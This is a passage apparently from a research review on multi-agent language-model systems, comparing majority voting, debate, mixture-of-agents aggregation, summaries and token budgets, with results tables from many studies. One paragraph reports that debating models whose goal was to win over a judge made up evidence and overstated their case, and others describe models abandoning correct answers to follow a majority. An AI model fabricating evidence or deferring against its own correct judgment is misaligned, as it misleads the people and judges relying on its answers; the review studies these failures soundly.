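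The exact figure depends on how cleanly the answer can be separated from the reasoning. Deleting the last line can leave the answer visible earlier in the text, as in Farmanfarmaian's masking test. In some models, the separate effects of the answer and the reasoning also don't add up to the effect of the full message, so no single percentage describes the split.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reaches a similar result by examining individual answers in five-agent debates on MMLU-Pro. In 487 cases, a model kept its answer after reflecting alone and after seeing only its peers' answers, but switched to a peer's answer after reading the full reasoning. The votes had not changed, so counting cannot explain these switches, though random variation may explain some. The switches included corrections, new mistakes and changes from one wrong answer to another.

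A second experiment in the same paper showed models a single peer's wrong answer and varied only the supporting text. A false explanation written for the specific question consistently made models more likely to adopt the wrong answer, while generic text had no consistent effect. So the models were responding to the content of the reasoning, even though it was wrong.

Careful comparison of traces can also depend on something other than correctness. In the experiment on early and late answers in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, three reviewing models also compared complete traces on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories. They chose the later answer 93.0% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, they chose it in 5.6% of cases.

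## When other models' reasoning lowers accuracy

An aggregator that reads its peers' reasoning can get questions wrong that it would have answered correctly alone. A fluent but mistaken argument may persuade it, or it may adopt a wrong answer because several peers agree on it. Weak proposers can also fill its prompt with errors. Most experiments give the aggregator the peers' answers and reasoning together, so they measure the harm without showing whether the answers or the reasoning caused it.

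*The Cost of Consensus* (2026), which examines debate between copies of the same model, describes the harm with two rates. The vulnerability rate *v* is the probability that a model abandons a right answer after reading its peers, and the recovery rate *r* is the probability that it corrects a wrong one. If the model's accuracy beforehand is *a*, reading the peers changes it by

(1 − *a*)*r* − *av*

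A model that is right half the time gains accuracy whenever *r* is larger than *v*. A model that is right 80% of the time gains only if *r* is more than four times *v*, so peers that help a weak model can easily harm a strong one.

Peers' messages may lower accuracy partly by making the prompt longer. In one comparison in *The Cost of Consensus*, models scored 62.0% after debating and 65.3% after revising their answers alone. The paper attributes part of this loss to prompt length, which it argues can disrupt a model's reasoning whatever the messages contain.

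### Debates that lower the group's score

In a debate, every participant is also an aggregator. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B into groups of three, some mixed and some made up of copies of one model. Each participant gave an answer with a short summary of its reasoning, then read the other two responses and revised its own, over two rounds. The questions, 100 per test, came from CommonsenseQA (which tests everyday knowledge), MMLU and GSM8K, with five repetitions. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a majority vote before and after the debate.

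| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 GPT-4o mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o mini, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT-4o mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT-4o mini, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT-4o mini, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
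| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Debate lowered the scores of all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. The standard errors are as high as 3.9 points, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The 12-point fall on MMLU for the group of one Llama and two Mistrals is well outside that range. Three copies of Mistral ended at 24.4% on the same test, about what guessing would score with four options, which suggests that some replies may not have given a usable answer.

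Weak partner models lowered accuracy more through their votes than through their arguments. GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.6% on MMLU. Voting with two copies of Mistral reduced that to 65.8%, and debating with them lowered it by another 7 points.

Wynn and colleagues also followed individual answers from round to round. They report that more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, though they plot the rates without printing the numbers. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the others agreed with it. It may have been deferring to the majority, but it had also read only arguments for wrong answers, and the question was probably hard. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every response contained both an answer and reasoning. It also has no control in which the models revise alone.

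### Why debating may add nothing to a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of debate's benefit comes from having several answers to vote on. Five copies of one small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, covering arithmetic, word problems, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common sense, and judgments of which response is more helpful and harmless. They then compared a vote on the first answers with votes taken after several forms of debate.

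| Average over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, every agent reads all the others | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds, every agent reads all the others | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds, each agent reads only some of the others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds, a central agent combines the responses | 65.5% | 60.9% |

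Voting scored 4.9 points above a single Qwen agent and 10.4 above a single Llama agent, while the best form of debate scored 1.7 and 7.9 points above them. On average, then, voting accounts for all of debate's gain, and the debate itself reduced that gain. The form of debate with a central agent, which is closest to the aggregators in earlier sections, scored below a single agent.

The average depends heavily on one benchmark, arithmetic, where Qwen's vote scored 99% and its two-round debate 76%. Without the arithmetic questions, the vote's lead over that debate disappears, and debate beat the vote on medicine and CommonsenseQA. The format may partly explain the arithmetic result. Replies were limited to 512 tokens and had to end with the answer, so an agent that discussed its peers' work at length could run out of space before giving it.

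Such details changed which method scored higher in Choi and colleagues' own tests on GSM8K. When they extracted answers with the method of an earlier debate paper, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. With their own stricter format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%.

They also offer a mathematical explanation for why debate might not help. It works like drawing balls from an urn. Each agent has an urn with some balls for each possible answer, and it answers by drawing one and putting it back. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer that the group gave, including its own. If the urn holds *S* balls, a share *p* of them for the right answer, and there are *N* agents, then the expected share after the round is

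(*Sp* + *Np*) / (*S* + *N*) = *p*

If five agents each have an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, on average three of them will answer correctly. That makes the new share of balls for the right answer 9/15, or 60% as before. If four are right, the share rises to 67%, and if only two are, it falls to 53%. Debate can change the share, but the gains and losses cancel on average, a property that makes the share a martingale.

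The theorem concerns the accuracy of individual agents. In the same example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, and a vote after one round of debate is right 67.5% of the time. The vote becomes slightly less accurate because the same first answers, whether good or bad by chance, have now influenced all five agents and made them less independent.

Choi and colleagues prove the result for agents that start with identical beliefs and all read one another's answers, and for a few other arrangements. More importantly, they assume that agents count their peers' answers and ignore the arguments, so the theorem can't show that peers' reasoning is useless.

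Real debates fit the theorem only roughly. The Qwen agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat over five rounds on most benchmarks, but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. These measurements start after the first round of debate. On arithmetic, the first measurement was 54.0%, whereas a single agent without debate scored 81.4%, so most of the drop seems to have occurred before the measurements started.

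To measure what agents would gain by keeping right answers, the researchers used an answer key to freeze each agent's answer as soon as it was right. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%. A version that needs no key, in which agents adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time, reached 75.8%, slightly below the plain vote. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, voting and debate stayed within 2 points of each other.

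### Logic puzzles on which debate helps

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), debate produced large gains on a logic puzzle in which every character is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). The models, usually three, assign a role to each character, then argue about the characters one at a time and revise their choices. A vote on each role decides the final solution, and a stronger model such as GPT-5 breaks ties.

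The share of puzzles that the group solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. The vote was a weak baseline, since the individual models averaged 35.3% on the four-character puzzles before any debate. But their average also rose, to 77.1%, so the gain did not come only from fixing bad voting. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the peers. Going through the characters one by one might have helped by itself, and none of the controlled experiments had the models do that on their own.

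To test whether the models followed good arguments, Wu and colleagues then had DeepSeek-R1 grade the soundness of each argument from 1 to 4. Models that followed arguments with a grade of 3 or 4 settled on the right role more than 90% of the time. Models that didn't were usually right less than 55% of the time. This is some evidence that the reasoning mattered, but it is partly circular, because a grader that can solve the puzzle will tend to give high grades to arguments for the right role, and models that follow those arguments will be right.

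Models also tended to stick with the majority answer. A model that started in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. When they started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% in one team. These corrections were rare, but they contributed more to the group's final accuracy than any other kind of change.

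The gains do not contradict the martingale theorem, because these models seem to have done more than count answers. A model can check a claim about a character against the puzzle's statements, which gives correct arguments an advantage that the urn model leaves out. A model that can't do this check benefits little, which may be why the weakest model almost never reached the right answer when the majority was wrong.

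### Weak proposers and the order of the prompt

Builders often mix different models, hoping their strengths will complement one another. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared such mixtures with Self-MoA, which takes every response from the single best model. With the same aggregator, six responses from the best of six models gave a win rate of 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while one response from each model gave 59.1%.

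The comparison was repeated on tasks with definite answers, using three small open specialist models, one each for general questions, code and mathematics. The aggregator, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, always read six full responses. One of the tasks, CRUX, tests whether a model can predict the inputs and outputs of short programs.

| Input to the aggregator | MMLU (corrected subset) | CRUX | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
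| None (best proposer alone) | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Two responses from each model | 67.9% | 42.9% | 64.4% |
| Best of 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six responses from the best proposer | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

On CRUX and MATH, every mixture scored lower than the best proposer did alone, so the aggregator was losing correct answers that this proposer would have supplied. The small aggregator in the previous section had a similar problem when it read weak solutions. On MMLU, where the three models were closer in ability, mixing did little harm.

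The experiment always used six responses, so each weak response replaced a strong one. The results therefore show the effect of replacing good responses with bad ones, which lowers accuracy more than only adding bad ones. Weak proposers also supply wrong answers along with poor reasoning, and the accuracy of a vote over the same mixtures might have fallen just as far. Without an answers-only condition, the experiment can't show that the reasoning caused the drop. The comparison also favors Self-MoA because Li and colleagues knew which model was best at each task. When they combined the three tasks into one, two of the mixtures beat Self-MoA, though by less than half a point.

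The order of the responses had a small effect in an earlier experiment, but it can matter much more. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran one-round debates among ten copies of a model and used the answer key to put the agents with right answers last. The figures are accuracies on two reasoning tasks.

| Model | Logical deduction, usual order | Right answers last | Geometric shapes, usual order | Right answers last |
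| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.2% | 64.0% | 25.2% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 81.8% | 64.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 90.4% | 72.2% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.6% | 99.6% | 79.6% | 81.6% |

The models gave more weight to the responses that came last, whether they were right or wrong. In a further test on three questions, the researchers listed 40 responses with the right answer and then added wrong ones at the end. Adding about 20 wrong responses halved accuracy, although the right ones still outnumbered them two to one.

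The order of the responses affected at least the smaller models, so those models were neither just counting votes nor judging the reasoning perfectly. With the usual order, Qwen2.5-3B scored 13 points lower on logical deduction after debate than a simple vote did. Since people building these systems don't know which responses are right, Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the most common answer last. That added 8.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B on logical deduction, but less than 4 points in most other cases.

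### Wrong answers with and without arguments

Conformity experiments come closer to isolating the effect of answers. They follow the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which participants went along with a group of actors' obviously wrong answer about 32% of the time. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models questions from nine tasks, along with the same incorrect answer from seven peers. The models abandoned their own judgment for the peers' answer in 13.3% of trials. The small model Llama-3.2-3B did so in 40.8%, and none of the others exceeded 16.9%.

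Other models' answers can therefore do harm even without their reasoning. Part of the harm comes from replying too quickly, since the rate fell to 6.7% when the models reasoned before answering. The models also responded to irrelevant group labels. A model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from its own group 16.4% of the time, but followed one from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time. Across all the kinds of groups tested, adding a peer from the other group who gave the right answer raised conformity to the model's own group from 16.7% to 21.4%. Reasoning first removed most of these effects.

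Larger models are also susceptible. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) describes a case in which a model reasons correctly about a question and still gives the majority's wrong answer. Since its own reasoning was correct, the model seems to have deferred to the majority rather than been persuaded by an argument. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested conformed, but mainly when the group's answer was close to the model's own. More distant answers had a negligible effect, and ten peers often had no more influence than five.

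Two experiments compare a bare answer with the same answer plus an argument, and their results conflict. In one, the single-peer test from *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, adding a false explanation specific to the question made GPT-4o adopt a wrong answer 22.6 percentage points more often than the answer alone did (interval 15.6 to 30.4 points). The researchers drew these 500 cases from questions on which full reasoning had already seemed to mislead a model, so the effect on ordinary questions is probably smaller. The result is consistent with the earlier experiment on Qwen3-4B, in which full solutions persuaded receivers more often than bare answers, whether right or wrong.

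In *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?* (Anagnostidis and Bulian, 2024), by contrast, models followed a recommendation less often when it came with an explanation. Llama 2 argued for each option of a multiple-choice question in turn, and Llama 2, Mixtral and Falcon then chose an option. The explanations may have made them less likely to follow the recommendation because they noticed flaws in the arguments for wrong options.

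The quality of the arguments may explain the difference. Llama 2 had to defend every option, including ones that are hard to defend, whereas the false explanations shown to GPT-4o were plausible. The format may also matter, because Anagnostidis and Bulian read each model's choice directly from the probabilities of the option letters, so the model could not examine a claim before choosing. When they showed Mixtral arguments for several options at once, it was better at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones, but its accuracy was still lower than with no arguments.

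An aggregator that reasons before answering seems able to resist much of the influence of other models' wrong answers when it sees only the answers, but there is less evidence that it can resist a plausible argument for a wrong answer.

### Instructions and training

Telling models to value correctness seems to do little. Wynn and colleagues told their debaters they would receive a payoff only for right answers, but the debaters lost right answers about as often as before, and sometimes more often.

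Changing the debaters' goal had a larger effect in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), where pairs of different models had to find mistakes in GPT-4's responses. When each debater's goal was to win over a judge, debaters made up evidence and overstated their case, and four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model alone. When the goal was consensus, stronger models gave up correct judgments, and pairs scored close to the average of their members.

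Chen and colleagues then asked debaters to add missing evidence, concede correct points and list possible weaknesses in their own claims. They also had to support claims with quotations, which the system checked for exact matches. Only this version had a higher average score than the stronger model. This result fits the idea that persuasive errors in the text cause part of the harm, though the version changed both the instructions and the checking.

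Training models with their peers' responses in the prompt can also help. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that in seven of eight cases, models trained this way had higher individual accuracy after a debate than models trained without those responses. The largest gain was on MATH, where an 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.8% with this training and 51.5% without it.

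## How much of the reasoning to pass on, and in what form

An aggregator that reads less of its peers' reasoning sees fewer wrong arguments that could mislead it, but it can also catch fewer mistakes. The amount of text also affects the system's cost and how well the aggregator can read its prompt.

### A token budget for eight proposers

Suppose eight proposers each write 10,000 tokens of private thinking, an 800-token solution and a 5-token answer. Together they generate 86,440 tokens regardless of what the builder passes on, so that choice changes only what the aggregator has to read.

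| What the aggregator receives | Tokens per proposer | Tokens from all eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking, solution and answer | 10,805 | 86,440 |
| Solution and answer | 805 | 6,440 |
| Summary of 256 tokens and answer | 261 | 2,088 |
| Answer only | 5 | 40 |

Reading the solutions adds about 7% to the tokens the system has already generated, so cutting the solutions down to final answers saves few tokens. Reading the thinking as well doubles the total. The amount of computation can grow faster than the number of tokens, because a standard language model compares each token with all the earlier ones. A prompt 13 times as long requires about 180 times as many comparisons.

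Summaries shorten the aggregator's prompt, but if a separate model writes them, that model first has to read the 86,440 tokens.

### Full thinking and long prompts

A proposer's full thinking includes its dead ends, its checks and the answers it rejected. Sometimes a rejected answer was right. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) examined the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-30B on 1,175 questions that each require four linked facts. When a model working alone answered wrongly, the right answer appeared in its thinking about 4% of the time. An aggregator with the full thinking could recover these answers, but only if it could tell them from the wrong answers that the proposers also rejected.

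Long prompts make this harder. A language model gives each token in its prompt a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose one crucial token gets 10,000 times the weight of any other. It receives 61% of the total weight in the 6,440-token prompt but only 10% in the 86,440-token prompt. Real models compute many sets of weights and can focus more sharply than this, but the extra tokens still draw weight away from the crucial one. Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. Eight attempts at one problem are especially difficult because the wrong steps closely resemble the right ones.

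The measured benefit of private thinking is small so far: hiding it from AggAgent lowered its scores only slightly.

### Training on the attempts instead of reading them

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, propose a way to avoid the long prompt. Their system briefly trains the aggregator on the attempts, then has it answer with only the question in its prompt. The training changes a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the rest of the model alone. Each step adjusts the adapter's weights φ to reduce

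*L*(φ) = −Σₖ Σₜ log *p*_φ(token *t* of attempt *k* | question, earlier tokens of attempt *k*)

Training on the attempts makes their text more probable, which by itself would mostly teach the model to imitate them, including their mistakes. Wu and colleagues therefore first prepare the adapter on about 12,800 mathematics problems, choosing starting weights from which this brief training leads to good solutions. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that trained on eight wrong attempts scored 26.7% on AIME 2026 with this preparation and 5.0% without it.

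The table gives that model's average accuracy on ten mathematics and science benchmarks. The researchers deliberately chose attempts that were mostly wrong.

| Method | All eight attempts wrong | At most three right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| Reads the attempts, then thinks and answers | 13.0% | 25.8% |
| Trains on the attempts, then answers | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| Ignores the attempts and thinks for up to 16,000 tokens | 28.5% | 28.5% |

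Training the model on the attempts scored about 10 points higher than having it read them, in both columns. But when every attempt was wrong, the model did even better by ignoring them and thinking for longer. Wu and colleagues suggest that their method produces better answers than the model could reach alone, but their figures support this only when some attempts are right.

They also tested whether their method counts votes. In sets with four to seven correct attempts, they swapped the final answers so that the majority answer was wrong, but left the reasoning unchanged. Aggregators that read the attempts lost up to 64 points, whereas the new method lost 5 to 17. A model that ignored the attempts would also pass this test, but other controls make it unlikely that the new method ignores them. For example, training on each attempt separately and voting on the eight resulting answers scored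 10.3 points lower than training on the attempts together.

The experiment doesn't show that the method solves the problems of long prompts, because the prompts it replaced were only about 6,200 tokens long. That is roughly the length of the written solutions in the budget above (6,440 tokens), while the full thinking is 86,440 tokens. The method also requires access to the aggregator's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

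### Written solutions, and which ones to show

Most of the experiments in earlier sections pass on written solutions, which include the steps that support the answer but omit the proposer's doubts and rejected alternatives. A solution can therefore look more certain than the reasoning that produced it.

Mistakes can also build up when models repeatedly rewrite each other's solutions. *ReM-MoA* measures this in the layered Mixture-of-Agents design. With three small models per layer, accuracy on MATH rose from 65.0% with one layer to 70.0% with three, then fell to 61.0% with nine. On MMLU-redux, a corrected version of MMLU, accuracy fell from 61.5% with one layer to 52.4% with nine.

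To address this, ReM-MoA selects which solutions each model sees. A reviewer model scores every solution and writes a reason for the score, and the system stores all of them. In the next layer, one model receives the best and the worst solution so far, another the two best, and the third the two worst. With nine layers, the system scored 81.0% on MATH and 68.9% on MMLU-redux.

The nine-layer system's accuracy across five benchmarks fell by an average of 4.3 points when models could see solutions only from the layer just before theirs, 2.5 points when all three models saw the same selection, and 1.5 points without the reviewer's reasons. Variety seems to help, but the comparison doesn't show whether the bad solutions themselves are useful, since no version used varied selections of good ones only. The system also makes 37 model calls per question, and the comparisons don't include a majority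 vote over 37 attempts.

### Summaries

A summary can preserve the structure of an argument and still omit the detail that shows the argument is wrong. If one of the mistaken proposers in the digit problem summarized its work as "I counted the solutions of *a* + *b* + *c* = 4 and got 15", it would leave out the words "allowing zeros", which are the clearest sign of the mistake.

*PARALLELMUSE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the long records of web-searching agents before combining them. A model condenses each record into a report on how the agent divided up the problem, which tools and partial answers it used, and how it reached its conclusion. This shortens the record by up to 99%. The aggregator then reads eight reports and is told not to treat agreement alone as a sign of correctness.

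The table compares a majority vote over eight runs with the full ParallelMuse system. BrowseComp-zh is a set of hard web searches in Chinese, and GAIA tests a mixture of research and reasoning.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-zh | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 44.0 → 49.0 | 38.8 → 44.3 | 69.9 → 72.8 | 24.2 → 32.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5 → 56.5 | 46.7 → 54.3 | 77.7 → 85.4 | 43.3 → 45.9 |
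| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30.0 → 39.0 | 45.0 → 50.2 | 70.9 → 74.8 | 26.1 → 37.6 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | 60.0 → 65.0 | 56.8 → 57.1 | 77.7 → 79.6 | 40.1 → 52.2 |

ParallelMuse won every comparison, but only part of the gain comes from the reports. The system also generates its runs differently, by returning to steps where the agent was uncertain and branching from there. This alone raised the average score of a single GPT-OSS-120B run on BrowseComp from 34.9% to 39.9%. Li and colleagues report that aggregation from reports still helps a great deal with ordinary runs. But they don't compare it with an aggregator that reads only the final replies, and in the AggAgent experiments, summaries did no better than final replies overall.

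They call the compression nearly lossless because few of the people, places and other items in a record contribute to the right answer. But they used the answer key to measure this. The model that writes a report doesn't have the key, so it has to judge relevance by the answer its run reached. It may discard a search result that supports a different answer, which is the evidence an aggregator would most need.

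*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes LeaP, a system in which proposers exchange summaries while they are still reasoning. They exchange them early because models recover poorly from a bad start. When the researchers made models continue from the first 15% of a wrong attempt, accuracy dropped by almost 20 points. In LeaP, each proposer pauses every few thousand tokens, summarizes its progress in at most 256 tokens, and receives summaries from some of the others. This reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy loss after a bad start from 19.9 to 7.8 points.

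The exchange raised the accuracy of individual attempts more than it improved the final vote. When each attempt received summaries from the four peers whose summaries differed most from its own, QwQ-32B's average over four benchmarks rose from 67.4% to 72.0%. After a vote, LeaP beat independent attempts by only one problem out of 70 in mathematics with each of the three models tested, and by 3 to 9 points on GPQA Diamond. In mathematics, a vote would apparently have supplied much of the information that the proposers got from one another.

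The 14-billion-parameter model did best on AIME 2024 with summaries from four peers, and its accuracy fell when it received more, up to 16. The extra text may have distracted the model or taken up too much of its token limit. Sixteen summaries can take up 4,096 tokens at each exchange, and the limit was 16,384 tokens in total. When the proposers exchanged summaries only once, eight peers were better than two.

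A single exchange also worked better early, giving 69.5% on AIME 2024 after 4,000 tokens and 65.3% after 12,000. An aggregator that reads finished attempts before it starts thinking also gets the other models' work early, but the proposers have finished by then and can no longer benefit.

LeaP typically fails in two ways. Small models sometimes leave part of their reasoning out of their summaries, so their peers never receive it. A model can also ignore the summaries it receives, as QwQ-32B did in one case after it concluded that it was working alone. Training on examples of successful exchanges helped a little, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's average on three mathematics sets from 48.0% to 49.9%, compared with 42.2% without any exchange.

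The summaries often also include a proposed answer. In one example from the paper, a model with a mistaken formula reads a peer's summary that ends with the right answer, 480, and adopts that answer after some discussion. LeaP's results therefore don't show how much the summarized reasoning helps apart from the answers.

### Only the steps where the attempts disagree

If several attempts share their first ten steps and differ at the eleventh, the aggregator could read the shared steps once and concentrate on the difference. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that does this. A program splits each attempt into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, producing a tree that branches where the attempts disagree. (*Reasoning Consensus* does something similar with graphs.) At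 each fork, a model called the auditor reads the path so far and the next few steps of every branch, then chooses the branch with the best support.

This roughly halved the input. AgentAuditor used 868 input tokens per question, compared with 1,698 for a model that judged complete attempts. At the same ratio, the 6,440 tokens of solutions in the budget above would shrink to about 3,300.

Accuracy improved as well. Across four ways of organizing the proposers, AgentAuditor's average on four benchmarks was 2.7 to 3.6 points higher than the majority vote's, whereas the model that read complete attempts did about as well as the vote. The difference was largest on minority-correct questions:

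| Method | GSM8K, minority correct | GSM8K, majority correct | AMC, minority correct | AMC, majority correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge reads complete attempts | 6.7% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 83.3% |
| Model solves the problem again | 34.7% | 76.9% | 3.6% | 75.0% |
| AgentAuditor | 65.4% | 97.3% | 81.8% | 91.7% |

The shorter input may not be the main cause. Yang and colleagues also train the auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches, so that it learns not to favor the branch with more supporters. When more than one answer survives, the auditor may solve the problem itself and pick the answer that matches its own. A fair test of the format would give the same trained auditor the complete attempts.

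The gains also shrank with stronger models. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor added 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.4 to 0.7 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was already right more than 92% of the time. AgentAuditor works best when attempts follow the same method until one goes wrong. In the digit problem, the proposers use different methods from the first step, so the auditor would have to compare whole approaches.

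### Signals computed from the text

The most economical designs use the reasoning without having an aggregator read it. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) applies a voting system called Propagational Proxy Voting, in which uncertain voters pass part of their vote to others. Qwen3-1.7B answered each MMLU-Pro question 128 times, and the researchers divided the attempts into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer. It keeps a large share of its vote if its eight attempts mostly agree, and passes the rest to groups with similar reasoning. Those groups do the same with what they receive, until all the votes settle on answers.

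To measure similarity, a second model converts each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers, and a program compares the lists. Attempts at the same question produce nearly identical lists because they discuss the same subject, so the program first subtracts the average list for that question. Without this subtraction, the method did no better than a majority vote.

Sakai and colleagues derive when a minority can win. Suppose *k* groups favor answer A and *m* groups favor B, with *n* groups in total. Groups on each side keep a share α of their vote and send a fraction λ of the remainder to the other side. The minority answer B wins if

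*n* [λ_A(1 − α_A)/α_A − λ_B(1 − α_B)/α_B] > *k* − *m*

In one philosophy question, ten groups chose the same wrong answer and six chose the right one. The majority kept 28.7% of its votes and sent 53.4% of the rest to the right answer, while the minority kept 32.7% and sent 48.1% of the rest to the wrong one. The left side of the inequality is about 5.4, which exceeds the majority's lead of 4, so the right answer wins. The majority's groups had reached their answer by unrelated arguments, while the minority's arguments were much alike.

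Over all 12,032 questions, the method scored 42.2% and the majority vote 40.7%. The 1.5-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the majority vote was a weaker baseline than it could have been. It counted the 16 group choices instead of all 128 attempts, and every tie was scored as wrong.

How much the reasoning contributes is also uncertain. The method's accuracy depended mainly on the rule for what share of its votes each group keeps, and in the best version that rule uses only the groups' answers. Similarity of reasoning determines where the rest of the votes go, and more elaborate ways of distributing them brought no improvement. Sakai and colleagues don't report results for a simple vote weighted by each group's agreement, which would show what the reasoning adds. The method also fails when the model is more consistent about a wrong answer than about the right one.

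### One model with the same budget

All these designs make sense only if several attempts are worth the tokens they use. In the example budget, eight proposers and an aggregator that thinks as long as each proposer does use 90,000 thinking tokens in total, which the builder could instead give to a single model.

Tran and Kiela compared one model with several multi-agent designs under the same limit on thinking. The table gives average accuracy for four models on two sets of questions that require several linked facts. In the last column, several workers answer independently and a judge picks one of their answers.

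| Total thinking limit | One model | Chain of workers | Debate | Independent workers and a judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With 1,000 tokens, the single model led the independent workers by 8.5 points, probably because each worker had too few tokens for its reasoning. At 10,000 tokens the lead was 0.6 points, and the single model had almost stopped improving while the workers were still catching up.

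The models often used far fewer tokens than these limits allowed. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 when working alone and about 530 in a chain of workers. This makes the single model's performance more impressive, but it also suggests that raising its limit to 90,000 might change very little on such questions.

Tran and Kiela explain the single model's advantage with a theorem from information theory. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* is everything in one model's context and *M* is a message written from *C*, then

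*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the context it came from, so every summary or solution is at best as informative as the full record. The theorem assumes a perfect reader, however, and it doesn't show that one long chain of thought is a better record than eight separate ones.

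The researchers tested the first limitation by damaging the context. When they replaced 30% of its tokens with random ones, Qwen3-30B still did better alone than as a chain of workers. At 70%, the chain did better. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to what an aggregator faces, hurt both designs, but the single model still did better.

In the nearest comparison on mathematics, by Wu and colleagues, a small model that thought alone for up to 16,000 tokens beat the same model reading eight mostly wrong attempts. Their selection of attempts favors the model that thought alone, and the total token budgets were not equal. A test with ordinary attempts and 90,000 tokens on each side would answer the builder's question more directly.

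## Why results differ between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks

Passing the proposers' reasoning to the aggregator has helped on some benchmarks and not on others. The kind of question might explain why, but two hypotheses about its effect make opposite predictions.

The checking hypothesis is that an aggregator gains most from reasoning it can verify. It can check a derivation line by line and notice a mistake, such as the words "allowing zeros" in the digit problem. It can't check a bare fact this way. If one proposer dates the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1494 and another to 1529, the aggregator has to recognize the right date, because rereading the two texts won't settle it. If the hypothesis is right, proposers' reasoning should help more on reasoning-heavy benchmarks than on knowledge benchmarks.

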